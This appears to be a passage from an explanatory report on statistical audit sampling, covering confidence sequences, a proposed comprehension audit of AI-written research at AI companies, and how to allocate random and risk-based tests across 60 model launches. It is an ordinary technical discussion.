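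After each transaction, the auditor updates the interval and stops once it is narrow enough. This would not be valid with an ordinary 95 per cent interval, because each extra look gives the auditor another chance to stop on a lucky result. Extending a sample after a deviation is invalid for the same reason.

A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after each item, with at most a 5 per cent chance that any of the intervals misses the truth. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to check elections. Officials draw ballots at random and can stop when the whole interval for the reported winner's share lies above half. If that never happens, they count every ballot.

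Both papers build the sequence from imaginary bets. For each possible value of the misstated share, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. When a gambler reaches $20, the auditor rules out that value, and the interval consists of the values that remain. Shekhar and colleagues also use two certain limits. The misstated share must be at least the share the auditor has already found to be misstated, and at most that plus the share of money not yet checked.

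The paper tests the method on simulated ledgers of 200 transactions. Selecting by value reached the target with significantly fewer checks than selecting with equal chances. Without the certain limits, equal-chance selection required checking nearly the whole ledger. The gain from selecting by value was largest when a few transactions held most of the money, and accurate scores reduced the number of checks further. A test on 250 items drawn from real house-sale prices, with invented errors, gave similar results, and better scores again saved more checks. The paper shows these savings in graphs but doesn't give an overall percentage.

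### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes audits for AI companies, in which auditors would check whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. The proposal combines auditors' judgment with random selection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, comments from human reviewers per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026.

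The auditors would pick a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and question its authors at short notice, without letting them use AI to answer. If the authors failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem. No company has tried this yet.

Auditors would have a limited number of audits and significant discretion over how to use them. They could choose work because it was important or new, or because automated measures suggested that nobody had looked at it closely. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to choose some work at random to track trends, and to report those results separately.

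Auditors could drop a candidate if their preparation suggested that its authors understood the work, but they would have to carry out any audit that was randomly selected to provide a statistical guarantee. If they could skip random picks that looked fine, failures would be overrepresented in the remaining audits and nobody could work out the selection probabilities.

The proposal's figures for how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure are correct for a very long list of launches. The table below compares them with exact figures from the hypergeometric formula for a list of 60.

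| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one (long list / 60) | 90% chance (long list / 60) | 99% chance (long list / 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 / 13 | 45 / 32 | 90 / 47 |
| 10% | 7 / 7 | 22 / 19 | 44 / 31 |
| 25% | 3 / 3 | 9 / 8 | 17 / 14 |

A developer with 60 launches cannot reach the long-list figure of 90 audits, but a company's researchers may produce thousands of contributions to sample from. Even 47 tests is too many for most auditors, and finding one failure does not show how common failures are. Bodkin and colleagues accept that when failure rates are low, auditors have to rely on signs of risk to find problems early.

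An auditor of launches can combine discretionary and random picks, and still project the results, by making the discretionary picks first and treating their probability of selection as 1. Suppose the auditor picks six launches on any grounds and then draws ten at random from the other 54. Each random launch then represents 5.4 launches. If all 16 tests are clean, the auditor can say with 90 per cent confidence that there were at most ten deviations among the 60 launches. If all 16 had been drawn at random, the limit would be six, so choosing six launches by discretion makes the estimate less precise. If a tip leads the auditor to test another launch after the draw, the result belongs in the audit report but not in the estimate.

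### Applying these methods to 60 launches

The Horvitz-Thompson formula gives much more precise estimates on long lists. If the developer had 4,400 minor launches instead of 44, with deviations at 300 of them instead of three, and the probability of selection were still 1/11, the standard deviation of the estimate would be 55. That is 18 per cent of the true number, compared with 183 per cent on the shorter list.

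An auditor with 60 launches also cannot train a model like the one in the tax experiment, which drew on 500 facts about each return and thousands of past audits, so the auditor would have to set the probabilities by judgment. Bad judgment would make the estimate less precise but not bias it.

The ledgers in the experiments by Shekhar and colleagues were only three or four times as long as the list of launches, so the list's shortness alone does not rule out savings from their method. How unevenly the harm is spread matters more. With harm weights of 100, 5 and 0.1, testing the four frontier launches and nine of the updates leaves only 4 per cent of the weight untested, so the auditor knows the affected share to within 5 percentage points for certain, without using probability theory. With the most even weights, 10, 3 and 1, the same certainty takes 54 tests, and random selection could save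 only a few of them.

Being able to stop at any time can also require more tests. To rule out three deviations among the 60 launches at 95 per cent confidence, a fixed plan needs 38 clean tests. A gambler who bets everything on each launch being clean also reaches the $20 needed for 95 per cent confidence after 38, but loses everything if one launch deviates. If he bets half his money each time, he can survive a deviation but needs 51 clean launches. An auditor might still accept the extra tests when testing launches as they happen, because it is hard to fix a year-end sample size before anyone knows how many launches there will be.

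Giving every minor launch a small chance of selection seems worthwhile even on this short list. The table compares three ways to use 16 tests, assuming every test is clean and the tiers are right. The limits for the two plans with random selection are at 90 per cent confidence.

| Plan | Most deviations in 60 | Largest affected harm share, weights 100, 5, 0.1 | Largest affected harm share, weights 10, 3, 1 |
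|---|---|---|---|
| 16 launches at random | 6 | 88% | 38% |
| 16 riskiest launches | 44 | 0.9% | 37% |
| 4 frontier, 8 updates and 4 minor launches | 18 | 1.3% | 15% |

Moving four tests from the updates to the minor launches reduces the possible number of deviations from 44 to 18. This barely changes the limit on harm under the steep weights but cuts it by more than half under the flat ones, so an auditor who isn't sure how steep the weights should be has good reason to choose this plan. The audit report should then give the limits instead of the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, which would be zero.
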